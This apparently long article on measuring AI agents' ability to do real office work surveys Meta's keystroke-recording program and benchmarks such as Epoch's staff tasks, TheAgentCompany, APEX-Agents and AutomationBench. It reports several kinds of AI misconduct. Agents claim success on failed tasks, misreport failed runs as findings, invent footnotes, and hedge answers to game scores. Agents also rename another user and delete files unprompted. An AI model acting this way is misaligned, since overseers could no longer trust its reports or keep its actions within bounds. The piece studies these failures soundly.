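In April 2026, Meta told US employees that software called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots, to train AI agents. Meta said its models needed examples of how people actually use computers, including things as basic as drop-down menus (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). It promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data for anything else. Platformer's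 *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that this ruled out performance reviews.

Meta employees initially couldn't opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the program. They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. When Meta announced the program, it was also preparing to cut up to 20% of its workforce. In June, it let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reports that they could also request a permanent exemption, though Meta seemed unlikely to grant every request.

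Later that month, Meta suspended the program after an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in mid-September that the program was still suspended and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said how it used the data or whether it had trained a model on it.

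Making participation optional would solve only part of the problem. An employee whose manager asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse, especially during layoffs. Employees also can't consent for everyone who appears on their screens. According to RTÉ, Meta's software covered hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn and the messaging service Slack. If the bookkeeping clerk agreed to a recording, it would include her suppliers' bank details and messages from colleagues who had declined to take part. A pause button helps only if she knows that something private is about to appear.

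The data may also be shared more widely than workers expect. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation of common workplace monitoring programs by researchers at three US universities. Some of the programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with outside companies without clearly disclosing it. These programs were not designed to collect AI data, but a company that adapts such software to record tasks could expose its staff in the same way.

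### Recordings for training and recordings for testing

Most of the recent news about recording workers, including the news about Meta's program, is about training AI and doesn't show how well a model can do the work. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India are wearing cameras to provide data for robots. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

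Testing also takes far fewer recordings than training, but it requires more of each one. Thousands of clips of people using drop-down menus can help train a model even if nobody knows why they opened the menus. A recording used in a test must have a clear task, a starting state that the tester can restore, and a way to tell whether the result is right. Meta's recordings of clicks and occasional screenshots would need a lot more work to provide these.

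A company that wants to use its recordings for both training and testing has to divide them carefully. If it split the clerk's Mondays at random, the same suppliers would appear in both sets, and the model might pass the hinge invoice because the new price was in its training data. Keeping all of her recordings out of training would show how well the model handles an unfamiliar clerk's work, though colleagues' recordings could still contain the price. Training on her earlier Mondays and testing on later ones would show how useful the model might be in her own office, where remembering the price of hinges is part of the job.

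## Researchers and companies testing models on their own staff's work

Some researchers and AI companies turn their own staff's work into tests. The people who did the work can supply the context and standards that other benchmark builders have to reconstruct. If the bookkeeping clerk wrote the test herself, she could avoid many of the problems with recordings, because she knows why she let the hinge invoice through and could quickly tell whether someone else's list was good enough to send to the finance manager. But the results of such tests come from a single workplace and usually from only a few tasks.

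### Saving a task while doing it

GDPval's experts wrote their tasks after finishing the work, sometimes long after. A software engineer can instead prepare a test while doing the job:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down a rough intention, such as "make the expense page load faster".
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the finished version.
3. A language model expands the rough intention into a specification that an agent can follow. It also writes conditions for a model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's work. The engineer checks that the conditions make sense.
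4. An agent receives the saved starting copy and the specification, and attempts the task.
5. The model judge grades the result, or the engineer does.

The first step takes a few minutes and avoids the trouble that builders of earlier benchmarks had in working out what the files looked like before anyone changed them. The third step is harder. Suppose the engineer made the expense page faster by storing the totals instead of having the application add them up each time. If the language model includes this in the specification, it tells the agent the main idea. If it makes stored totals a condition for passing, the judge will fail an agent that found another way to make the page just as fast. The engineer has just solved the problem and so is well placed to notice both mistakes.

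An engineer who grades an agent's attempt at their own task can simply judge whether it could replace their version. This makes it practical to test more tasks with unclear goals or hard-to-check results, which most benchmarks undersample because they are hard to evaluate. The engineer also learns which parts of the job an agent can already do in one attempt, which helps justify the extra work.

Some work, such as a strategy document or exploratory research, is too fuzzy even for this method because it is hard to write conditions for what makes it good. One way around this is to make such work part of a larger task with a clearer goal. An agent that has to reach an ambitious research result must decide what to try first and when to give up on an idea, even if nobody grades those decisions separately. Other qualities of the work only become visible later. For example, an engineer who grades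 a code change the same day can't know whether it will fail in six months.

### Twenty gradings for the price of one task

Human grading is affordable only if it takes much less time than the work. A reasonable target is to spend about as much on grading a task, over its whole lifetime, as it cost a person to do the task once. If one grading takes 5% of the original effort, the number of gradings is

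cost of the work / cost of one grading = 1 / 0.05 = 20

For a job that took the engineer 20 hours, each grading should therefore take no more than an hour. Testing six models three times each would require 18 gradings and use nearly the whole budget. When the next models came out, the engineer would have to exceed the budget, stop using the task or rely on a model judge. With a reliable model judge, no one would need to grade each new test by hand, although someone would still have to confirm that the judge agreed with the engineer.

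The 5% figure is an expectation about people who have just done the work themselves, and results from other benchmarks suggest that the real share could vary a lot. GDPval's reviews took 27% as long as the original work on average, so four reviews would take longer than the work itself. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed less than 1% of the time that freelancers reported spending on the work.

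The two benchmarks used different questions and kinds of files, but the quality of the work probably also explains part of the gap. Nearly all the early deliverables in the Remote Labor Index failed. Evaluators can reject obviously unfinished work almost immediately, but they need much longer to judge borderline work. So grading may become more expensive as models improve, at least until they are good enough that people stop checking every detail.

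### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried a simpler version of this design in February 2026. Ho picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had already done, most of them his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. He chose tasks he expected to be difficult. The agents failed all three, Epoch AI reported.

| Task | Result | Ho's estimate of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho gave AI an even chance |
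|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | A readable article with too many small errors to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

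The first result shows why it helps to have a grader who knows the work. Claude Code quickly built a site that looked good and responded to the user's choices. Ho knew what the original model predicted, so he noticed that the new version showed far too little economic growth. Someone who had never used the original might have accepted it. Ho guessed that the task would take several days even for someone who knew the research.

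For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received the survey questions, the results and Epoch's earlier articles. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions, and gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho then sent about forty comments in two rounds, because he usually gets comments from colleagues on his own drafts. Claude added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho concluded that he would rather start again. OpenAI's formula for estimating time savings doesn't account for cases like this, where a person spends time coaching the model and then has to do the whole job anyway.

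The third task normally takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. Claude, working through a browser extension, had trouble copying the text at all. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, handled the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't press it, but the episode shows a risk of testing agents on live accounts rather than in an environment the tester can reset.

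Ho found writing the article easier than building the web interface, but he expected AI to take longer to master the writing. Improvements in writing are hard to measure, which makes it hard to train a model to write better. Software also offers AI companies a larger market. By Ho's figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and 350,000 writing jobs, and the engineers earn nearly twice as much. A researcher who picks test tasks by how hard they are for people could therefore misjudge which tasks AI will automate first.

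The agents in this test are now well out of date. The three tasks also covered only part of Ho's job, and he expected to move on to other work if AI learned to do them. For example, even if a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

### Eleven tasks for six models

Epoch then extended the idea to more of its staff's work in a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

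The new conditions were fairer to the models because a new employee would also start without years of memories of how Epoch works. They were also stricter, because the models, unlike a new employee, couldn't ask a colleague what a vague instruction meant or show someone a draft before handing it in. Ho had given Claude forty comments on its article in February, but the models in October got none.

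In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' deliverables against a rubric based on what it expects from its own employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Models with openly downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

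One of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from a pilot experiment where it had to test other language models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. This error is more serious than leaving out a graph, because a reader who trusted the report would believe something false. To catch it, a grader has to check why the runs failed as well as whether the report describes them clearly.

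Asked to make a graphic, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information into one chart that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one. The designer had presumably learned from past work what to leave out, which is difficult to explain in written instructions or infer from examples.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for Epoch's employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general capability index, on which Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

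These three rounds don't show a single trend because the scoring changed. In February, Ho judged the work by whether he would use it, while the October score gave credit for partly successful work. A model that scored 65% in October could have failed every task by Ho's standard.

### Why 65% still means rejected work

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these deliverables if an employee had submitted them. A score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work, because rubric items can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

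Suppose the furniture manufacturer graded the clerk's list of invoices on ten items. Six cover details such as the format and the spelling of suppliers' names, and one covers whether the list includes the duplicate bill. An agent that missed only the duplicate would score 90%, but the company would still pay the supplier twice. Before relying on the list, the finance manager would have to check all 60 invoices, which is most of the clerk's job.

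A model can satisfy most of a rubric while producing hardly any finished work. Suppose each task has ten rubric items and the model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all ten is then its chance of meeting one, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
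| 99% | 90% |

Real errors aren't independent. One misunderstanding can ruin half a report, while an easy task may have no errors at all, so the true share of perfect deliverables could be higher than the table suggests. But the pattern helps explain why usefulness can lag behind scores. Going from 65% to 80% would look like a large improvement on a chart, but a manager would still have to send back about nine deliverables out of ten. Going from 90% to 99% would look smaller but would reduce the number sent back far more.

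Rejected work can still save time if the remaining errors are easy to find and fix. A missing link takes a minute to add, whereas GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment would have to be run again. The average rubric score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Epoch could learn more by recording how long its staff take to bring each deliverable up to standard and comparing that with how long the task takes them from scratch.

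### The chart task that Epoch removed

Epoch's tests originally included a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its daily work. This is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a high score, because wrong charts would put Epoch's own publications at risk.

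Removing tasks that models can already do from a test makes the average score harder to interpret. If a model scores 100% on a chart task and averages 65% on 11 others, its overall average is about 68%. Removing the chart task lowers the average to 65%, although the model hasn't changed.

Scores hide more progress each time the tester removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, the best model might average 65% on ten tasks. A year later, a new model might complete three of them perfectly and average 65% on the other seven. If the tester removes those three, the published score is still 65%, even though the organization has handed over almost a third of the tasks to AI.

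Testers still have good reasons to retire tasks. Grading takes staff time, and a task that every leading model passes no longer helps tell them apart. Testers can keep the results interpretable by reporting how many tasks they have retired and why. They can also run an older model on the new set, as Agents' Last Exam did when it replaced some of its tasks. For an employer, the number of retired tasks may be more useful than the test scores, because it counts work that people have stopped doing themselves.

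### Code changes and research problems at OpenAI

AI companies have a particular reason to test models on their own engineers' work, since a model that can do this work can help build its successor. OpenAI has included such tests in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. One test gives the model the code from before an OpenAI employee changed it and a description of what the change should achieve, then checks the result with hidden tests.

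Code is unusually easy to capture this way because programmers already use software that stores every version of their files. The starting state and the finished change are both available, even if nobody planned a test. But the hidden tests check only whether the new code behaves correctly, so a model can pass with code the company wouldn't use. An engineer reviewing the change would also ask whether colleagues could understand it and whether it would cause trouble later.

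Another of OpenAI's tests consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. In a typical problem, something goes wrong while a model is being trained, and nobody knows why. The model being tested gets the code and the records from the training run and has to explain the cause.

Choosing problems by the delay they caused selects ones where help would have been valuable. It also makes the test much harder than ordinary work at OpenAI, so a model could get a low score and still be able to do most of the routine work there. With only 20 problems, each one counts for five percentage points, and a small difference between two models could be due to luck. The set also leaves out problems that OpenAI's staff never solved, because there would be no answer to grade against.

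Outside researchers can't inspect the private code behind these tests or check the grading. Keeping the code private also makes other companies' models less likely to have seen the answers, though OpenAI could still train its own models on it.

### A small sample from one employer

Epoch's October average covers 11 tasks, each attempted once, so raising a model's score on one task from 30% to 80% would raise its average by about 4.5 points. Agents' scores often vary between attempts, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of which is more useful. The gap between 65% and work that Epoch would accept is much harder to attribute to chance, especially as no model met that standard in October or November.

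Epoch is also an unusual employer. Few companies need someone to design experiments on language models or study AI data centers, and Epoch's staff know more than most office workers about how to instruct an AI agent. Ho acknowledged that he could say little about when AI would take over other people's jobs and suggested that people in many fields try the same exercise. Their results would be hard to combine into one figure because each workplace would set its own tasks and standards. But they could show whether models fail for similar reasons in places as different as a law office and a hospital's billing department.

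Ho knew he was reading an AI system's work, whereas GDPval's graders compared deliverables without knowing who had made them. That knowledge could have made him stricter or more lenient. He complained that Claude's article didn't explain terms to his liking, but a colleague might have explained them differently too. He might also have been impressed that an agent could do the task at all. This possible bias matters more for the article's style than for its errors, because the invented footnotes would be unacceptable whoever had written them.

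A partial remedy is to ask a colleague to do the same task and then give the grader both versions with the names removed, though the grader might still recognize the colleague's style or the model's. Colleagues' scores would also show how often a competent person meets every item on the rubric at the first attempt. A model's score of 65% would look better if colleagues typically scored 85% on their first drafts than if they scored 100%.

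A sample from one company is much less of a problem for an employer who only wants to know whether to use AI for its own work. The furniture manufacturer could save the ledger on ten Monday mornings, let an agent check the invoices, and compare the agent's lists with the clerk's. The clerk would be the best-informed judge, but she would be deciding whether a machine could take over part of her job. The finance manager has less at stake and reads the list every week, but may not know about the phone call that made the hinge invoice valid.

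## Building a simulated workplace the model can act in

If the furniture manufacturer only wants a list of invoices to hold back, a saved copy of the ledger is enough for a test. If it also wants the agent to pay the valid invoices, ask the purchasing manager about the hinges and email the supplier who billed twice, the agent needs an account to pay from, a manager who replies and a working outbox. The tester then has to check what the agent changed as well as what it wrote.

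### What the workplace has to contain

The applications need real data behind their screens. In *OS-Omni*, each stand-in application saves its records to a local store, and the grading program reads those records directly. This is more reliable than judging by the last screen, which might show "Payment sent" even though the money went to the wrong supplier.

Permissions determine what the agent can see and do. A bookkeeping clerk can probably prepare a payment but not approve it. If the test lets the agent do both, the agent may finish the job in a way that no employee could.

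Some information isn't in any file, so the agent also needs colleagues to ask. A language model can play these colleagues if the builder writes down what each one knows. The colleagues should give every agent the same facts, and only when asked.

The simulated workplace also needs a fixed date. The bank application in OS-Omni always treats June 1, 2026 as today, so a transfer due on June 3 is still pending whenever someone runs the test. Before each task, the software restores the application's standard data, adds the records for that task, opens the application and verifies the starting state. Simulated colleagues must also be reset between tasks, or the purchasing manager's memory might include a question from the previous agent.

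### A software company with simulated staff

*TheAgentCompany* is an early simulated workplace, released in December 2024 by a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates a small software company and has 175 tasks in programming, project management, human resources, finance and other office work. The company's internal websites run on open-source programs: GitLab for code, Plane for project planning, ownCloud for documents and RocketChat for messages. Other researchers can install the simulation on their own computers and reset it.

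Each simulated colleague has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes all their replies, whichever model is being tested. In one finance task, the agent fills in a US tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. The researchers examined an early version of all 41 tasks that involve colleagues and found only one run that went wrong because of a colleague's instructions. However, the simulated colleagues may be easier to deal with than real ones, who can be busy or misremember things.

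A task has several checkpoints, each worth a number of points. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In one task, for example, the agent must move unfinished work to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, run a program that measures how much of the code has tests, and write a report. An agent that earns four of the eight points scores 0.25, one that earns seven scores about 0.44, and one that earns all eight scores 1.

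In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks. The revised paper added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Under the scoring formula, those scores mean it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most failures were not near misses. These results are too old to show what current agents can do. Researchers have continued to use the simulated company, and *TheMCPCompany* (2025) built a larger set of tools on top of it.

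Some failures would look strange in an office. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next on the team, got a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on RocketChat, so it renamed a different user to match. Few companies would let a new employee rename other users, which shows why permissions matter. Agents also did better on programming than on administrative and financial tasks, although most people would find the programming harder.

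Building all this by hand took 20 people about 3,000 hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. The team mostly chose tasks with clear goals because programs had to check the results. It couldn't afford to have professionals attempt the same tasks, so there is no human baseline.

### Project worlds in banking, consulting and law

TheAgentCompany's builders invented its tasks mostly from their own knowledge of such workplaces. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) first had professionals carry out whole projects. Each project started from a scenario, such as planning a wellness company's expansion into new countries. Team members took roles such as partner and analyst, and one expert played the client. Over five to ten days, they emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

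The files and messages they left behind became a "world" for agents to work in. There are 33 worlds, averaging 166 files each. The clutter in them is probably more believable than files added only to distract an agent, because the team produced it while trying to finish a project. But the team knew it was building a test, and its client had no money at stake.

The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. One short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate financial file. While writing the tasks, the experts tested them on leading agents and adjusted them to keep them challenging. Other experts did a fifth of the tasks from scratch. They needed about 19% less time than the writers had estimated, and their work exposed a minor flaw in about one task in ten.

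Although the agent can edit files and use email, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written answer. APEX-Agents therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find and combine information in a realistic workplace, rather than whether it can safely change things there. Agents were never asked to delete files, but they did so in 36 of 30,720 runs, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of the deleted files.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the expert's rubric. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, 24.0%. It passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% on all eight. The lower figure would matter more to an employer who can't tell good attempts from bad ones.

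In July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised set, with 80 tasks per profession, that gives no credit for such hedging. Experts also made sure each task had one correct answer, and often placed the deciding fact in an email or document. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, even though they had been told in the instructions that useful information might be there, while Gemini 3.8 Flash searched in 93.1%. Sol and Kimi scored considerably higher when they did search.

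Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Part of the rise from 24.0% comes from revising the tasks, because clearer tasks raised scores overall. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that the best scores on the original tasks in early September were about 68% in law, 67% in consulting and 56% in banking. Other testers may get different results because, as *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out, Mercor runs models at maximum reasoning effort with its newest tools.

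### Forty-seven applications and their planted mistakes

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades only the records and messages that exist when the agent stops, not the agent's written answer. Shepard and Salimans both work at Zapier, which sells software for automating work across business applications. The benchmark has 47 simulated applications and 600 public tasks, divided equally among sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Official scores come from a separate private set of 657 tasks.

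The team started from workflows that customers had sent to Zapier along with complaints about its AI agents. It grouped the workflows, removed the customers' data and had language models write tasks with similar patterns. It then made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names and rules that override one another.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a sales task in which the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The sales database also contains deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The deal is worth €120,000, and the correct dollar value is $156,000, using the newer of two exchange rates in a spreadsheet (1.30 rather than 1.10). Another sheet lists both an old and a new category for the customer. The rule for whom to notify is in an email and adds a second team if the customer has an urgent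 support case. There is an urgent case, but it belongs to the parent company's account.

To pass the task, the agent must pass all six checks. Three require it to close the correct deal and send the correct details to two teams. The other three require it not to send an announcement to any of three wrong addresses, because otherwise it could pass by emailing everyone.

In AutomationBench, the agent sends commands to simulated applications. It has to search about 500 commands for the right ones, and it can't ask anyone for help. The applications imitate real error messages but don't require a login, so the benchmark tests whether an agent follows written rules, not how it works within an employee's access rights.

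At launch in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%. It reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows without the planted difficulties, so the low scores don't mean that agents failed at ordinary automation. Small models also completed roughly 80% to 100% of the hard tasks when given hints about which commands to use. The hints left out the values, so agents still had to look them up. This is good evidence that most of the tasks are solvable.

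Scores have risen sharply since then. On version 1.0.6, Zapier lists best scores of 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Gemini 4 models lead in every area except human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads. Even using the best model in each area would get only about 58% of the tasks done correctly.

The same work scores much higher under a different scoring method. Gemini 4 Neon gets 79.3% on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, which counts the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives and breaks no rule gets most of the credit, whereas Zapier gives it none. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best score in July was 48.6% under this method, so the improvement doesn't depend on Zapier's choice of metric.

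Zapier has a commercial interest in what the benchmark shows. Clifton (2026) explains in *Introducing AutomationBench* that the company first built it to choose models for its own use. Shepard and Salimans tested agents with Zapier's tools in place of the standard commands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. Simpler tools plausibly do help, but the higher score is also a reason to buy Zapier's product. Outsiders can rerun the public tasks and inspect the checks, but they can't see the customer complaints and so can't judge how well the tasks represent them.

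### Letting a language model run the office

Few researchers can spend thousands of hours building a simulated company, and for many jobs there is no software they could install. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to simulate the workplace. When the agent gives a command, such as requesting a list of hospital rooms, the simulator makes up the response. The builders give it a set of rules, a list of possible commands, a starting state and notes on how the state should change. Because no database keeps track of the rooms, the simulator has to stay consistent with the starting state and everything that has happened in the conversation.

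OccuBench covers 100 work scenarios with 382 tasks, including emergency triage, customs processing and mine ventilation. Adding a job mostly means generating another description. The builders can also create faults by changing the simulator's instructions. In one version, the simulator sometimes leaves out data without giving an error. The average success rate of nine models fell from 67.5% to 53.4% there, mainly because the models didn't notice the missing data.

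A simulator can change the job. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on the same tasks with two different simulators. The agents' average score was 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. In a hospital task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed, because the correct answer was the room that another patient had just left. In a support task, GPT-5.2 omitted the only suitable specialist from the staff list.

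Part of this drop may come from the researchers having kept only tasks that agents could solve with Gemini as the simulator. But a third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave an average of 63.4% and ranked pairs of agents in the same order as Gemini 86% of the time. Rankings from a good simulator therefore seem fairly reliable, while the scores depend on which model simulates the workplace.

Even a good simulator can be inconsistent about numbers. In a delivery task, the vehicle's battery must stay above 15%. One agent recharged first and arrived with 82%, having used 18 percentage points. Another made the same trip starting with 28% and arrived with 12.5%, having used only 15.5. Ordinary code would have calculated the same consumption for both. The second agent would have failed either way, but an agent starting with 32% would pass or fail depending on which figure the simulator used.

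*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses language models earlier in the process. The system turns a short description into an organization whose members have roles, managers, private files and limited permissions. Language models play the members, who follow a shared calendar, delegate work to assistants and ask for revisions. One simulated financial modeling firm started with 27 files and produced 470 more in six simulated months. The researchers then pick an assignment and save the materials its owner could see at that point in the simulation, without the later solution.

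Each agent starts with the same saved workplace, which experts can check for errors in advance. The benchmark has 406 tasks from 23 organizations, and 71 experts commented on the tasks and rubrics. GPT-6 Astra completed 74.4% of the tasks, compared with 58.4% for Grok 4.7 and 50.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Nobody has yet shown that these organizations behave like real ones, and Wei and colleagues list validation against professional practice as future work. They report that training a small model on OfficeTown's material raised its score on APEX-Agents from 9.4% to 19.4%, and its score on a test of command-line tasks from 42.3% to 63.6%. The APEX-Agents gain could mean that the simulated work resembles the experts' work, but because the command-line score rose by more percentage points, the training may simply have taught the model to use tools better.

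An office generated by a language model is also likely to contain stereotypical problems, such as a late report or a missing signature, but probably not a clerk's habit of ignoring differences under five dollars. Expert reviewers can remove things that look wrong, but they are less likely to notice that something ordinary is missing.

### From a refund request to a test

One of OccuBench's simulator errors involved the return of an order with a delivery date in November 2023 and a 30-day return window. GPT-5.2 used 2026 as the current year and rejected the return, whereas Gemini approved it. Hu and colleagues count the rejection as an invented rule, but many real shops would have refused the return too. The builder could have prevented the disagreement by specifying the current date and the return policy.

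In this invented example, the furniture manufacturer also sells desks online. In its support records, a customer writes that a desk arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The support worker finds the order, confirms that the desk arrived less than 30 days ago and gets a manager's approval because the refund is over $200. Then the worker refunds the $240 the customer paid and sends a confirmation.

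The builder first needs to know whether such requests are common. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* by grouping more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants and writing scenarios for the larger groups. Two people then had to accept each simulated environment before its developer wrote the full task. The furniture company could group its support emails the same way, then replace the real customer with an invented one.

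The builder sets the date to June 1, 2026, and creates a record for a customer named Dana Reed. Her desk arrived on May 8 and cost $240, discounted from $280. The records also include a chair she bought in March and another customer named Dana Reid.

A shared folder contains the current refund policy, which allows refunds of the price paid for damaged goods within 30 days and requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The folder also contains last year's policy, which allowed only 14 days. If the support worker had made an exception for a loyal customer, the builder would have to add that exception to the policy or choose another case.

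The agent can search orders, read emails and files, message the manager, issue a refund and reply to the customer. The builder must decide whether the refund command itself blocks refunds over $200 that the manager hasn't approved. Blocking them is more like a well-designed payment system, but allowing them shows whether the agent follows the policy when nothing forces it to. The simulated manager approves the refund if the agent gives the order number, describes the damage and requests the right amount, and otherwise asks for what is missing.

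**Final check.** A program reads the records after the agent stops.

| Required result | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The desk order has exactly one refund, for $240 | Refunding the list price or paying twice |
| The manager's approval is earlier than the refund | Skipping approval or asking afterwards |
| The reason code is "damaged" | Recording the wrong reason |
| Dana Reed has a confirmation that mentions $240 | Forgetting her or writing to Dana Reid |
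| No other order has changed | Trying several orders until one works |

The reason code can make the check too strict. An agent that types "cracked leg" instead of the expected code fails, even though it made the right decision. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of support tasks, where a correct decision fails if the agent records it with nonstandard values. The builder can avoid this by giving the agent a menu of codes.

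The last check has the opposite problem, since an agent that does nothing passes it. If each check earned points separately, that agent would score 20%. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), AutomationBench 1.0.6 removes this kind of credit.

Before using the test, the builder should complete the task by hand and confirm that the program accepts the result. The builder should also make a few deliberate mistakes, such as refunding $280 or skipping the manager, and confirm that the program rejects them. The builder can then create new tests by making small changes to the records. For example, if the desk arrived on April 20 instead, the right outcome is a polite refusal, and an agent that refunds every damaged desk will fail.

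## What is lost between the job and the test

The refund test has a fixed date, one current policy and a manager who answers at once. On a real shift, the support worker might not know which policy applies, might wait two hours for the manager, and might hear from Dana Reed again when a second leg cracks. Test builders usually leave out these complications because they make a test hard to reset and score.

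*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty remains even when a worker has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. In the paper's example, a human resources employee has to determine the official service date for staff who joined through a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and a benefits administrator, and these may conflict.

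Barres and colleagues used a language model to check the papers describing 522 prominent AI benchmarks for six organizational conditions, such as scattered information and divided authority. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) included any of these conditions, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index included none. The share rose from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those from 2026. The check would have missed any condition the papers didn't describe. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which builds workplace benchmarks.

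### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The bookkeeping clerk could explain her five-dollar rule if asked, but she may be unable to explain other things she knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about such tacit knowledge in 1966. Barres and colleagues summarize it as knowledge that people can't necessarily put into words and that others have to infer from examples or practice. The clerk may feel that an invoice looks wrong before she knows why, perhaps because its layout differs slightly from the supplier's usual one.

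A builder can drop tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, as OpenAI did for GDPval, or ask an expert to write down as much of that knowledge as possible. Both choices probably raise a model's score, because the first removes work that a newcomer would struggle with and the second tells the model what the expert took years to learn. Barres and colleagues found tacit knowledge in only two of the 522 benchmarks. A fairer test might give the agent a year of the clerk's old lists and see whether it works out her rules. Models might do well on this, since they also learn from examples.

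Written procedures also leave out how people adapt them. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people use plans as resources while they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. Hua and colleagues draw on this work to argue that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or roles change. The clerk's procedure is to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note. If the delivery note is missing, she might phone the warehouse, check whether the workshop has already used the table legs, or leave the invoice until Tuesday, depending on who is in. A builder who watched her on one Monday could easily write "phone the warehouse" into the specification, and the agent would no longer have to decide.

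### Finding out what the task is

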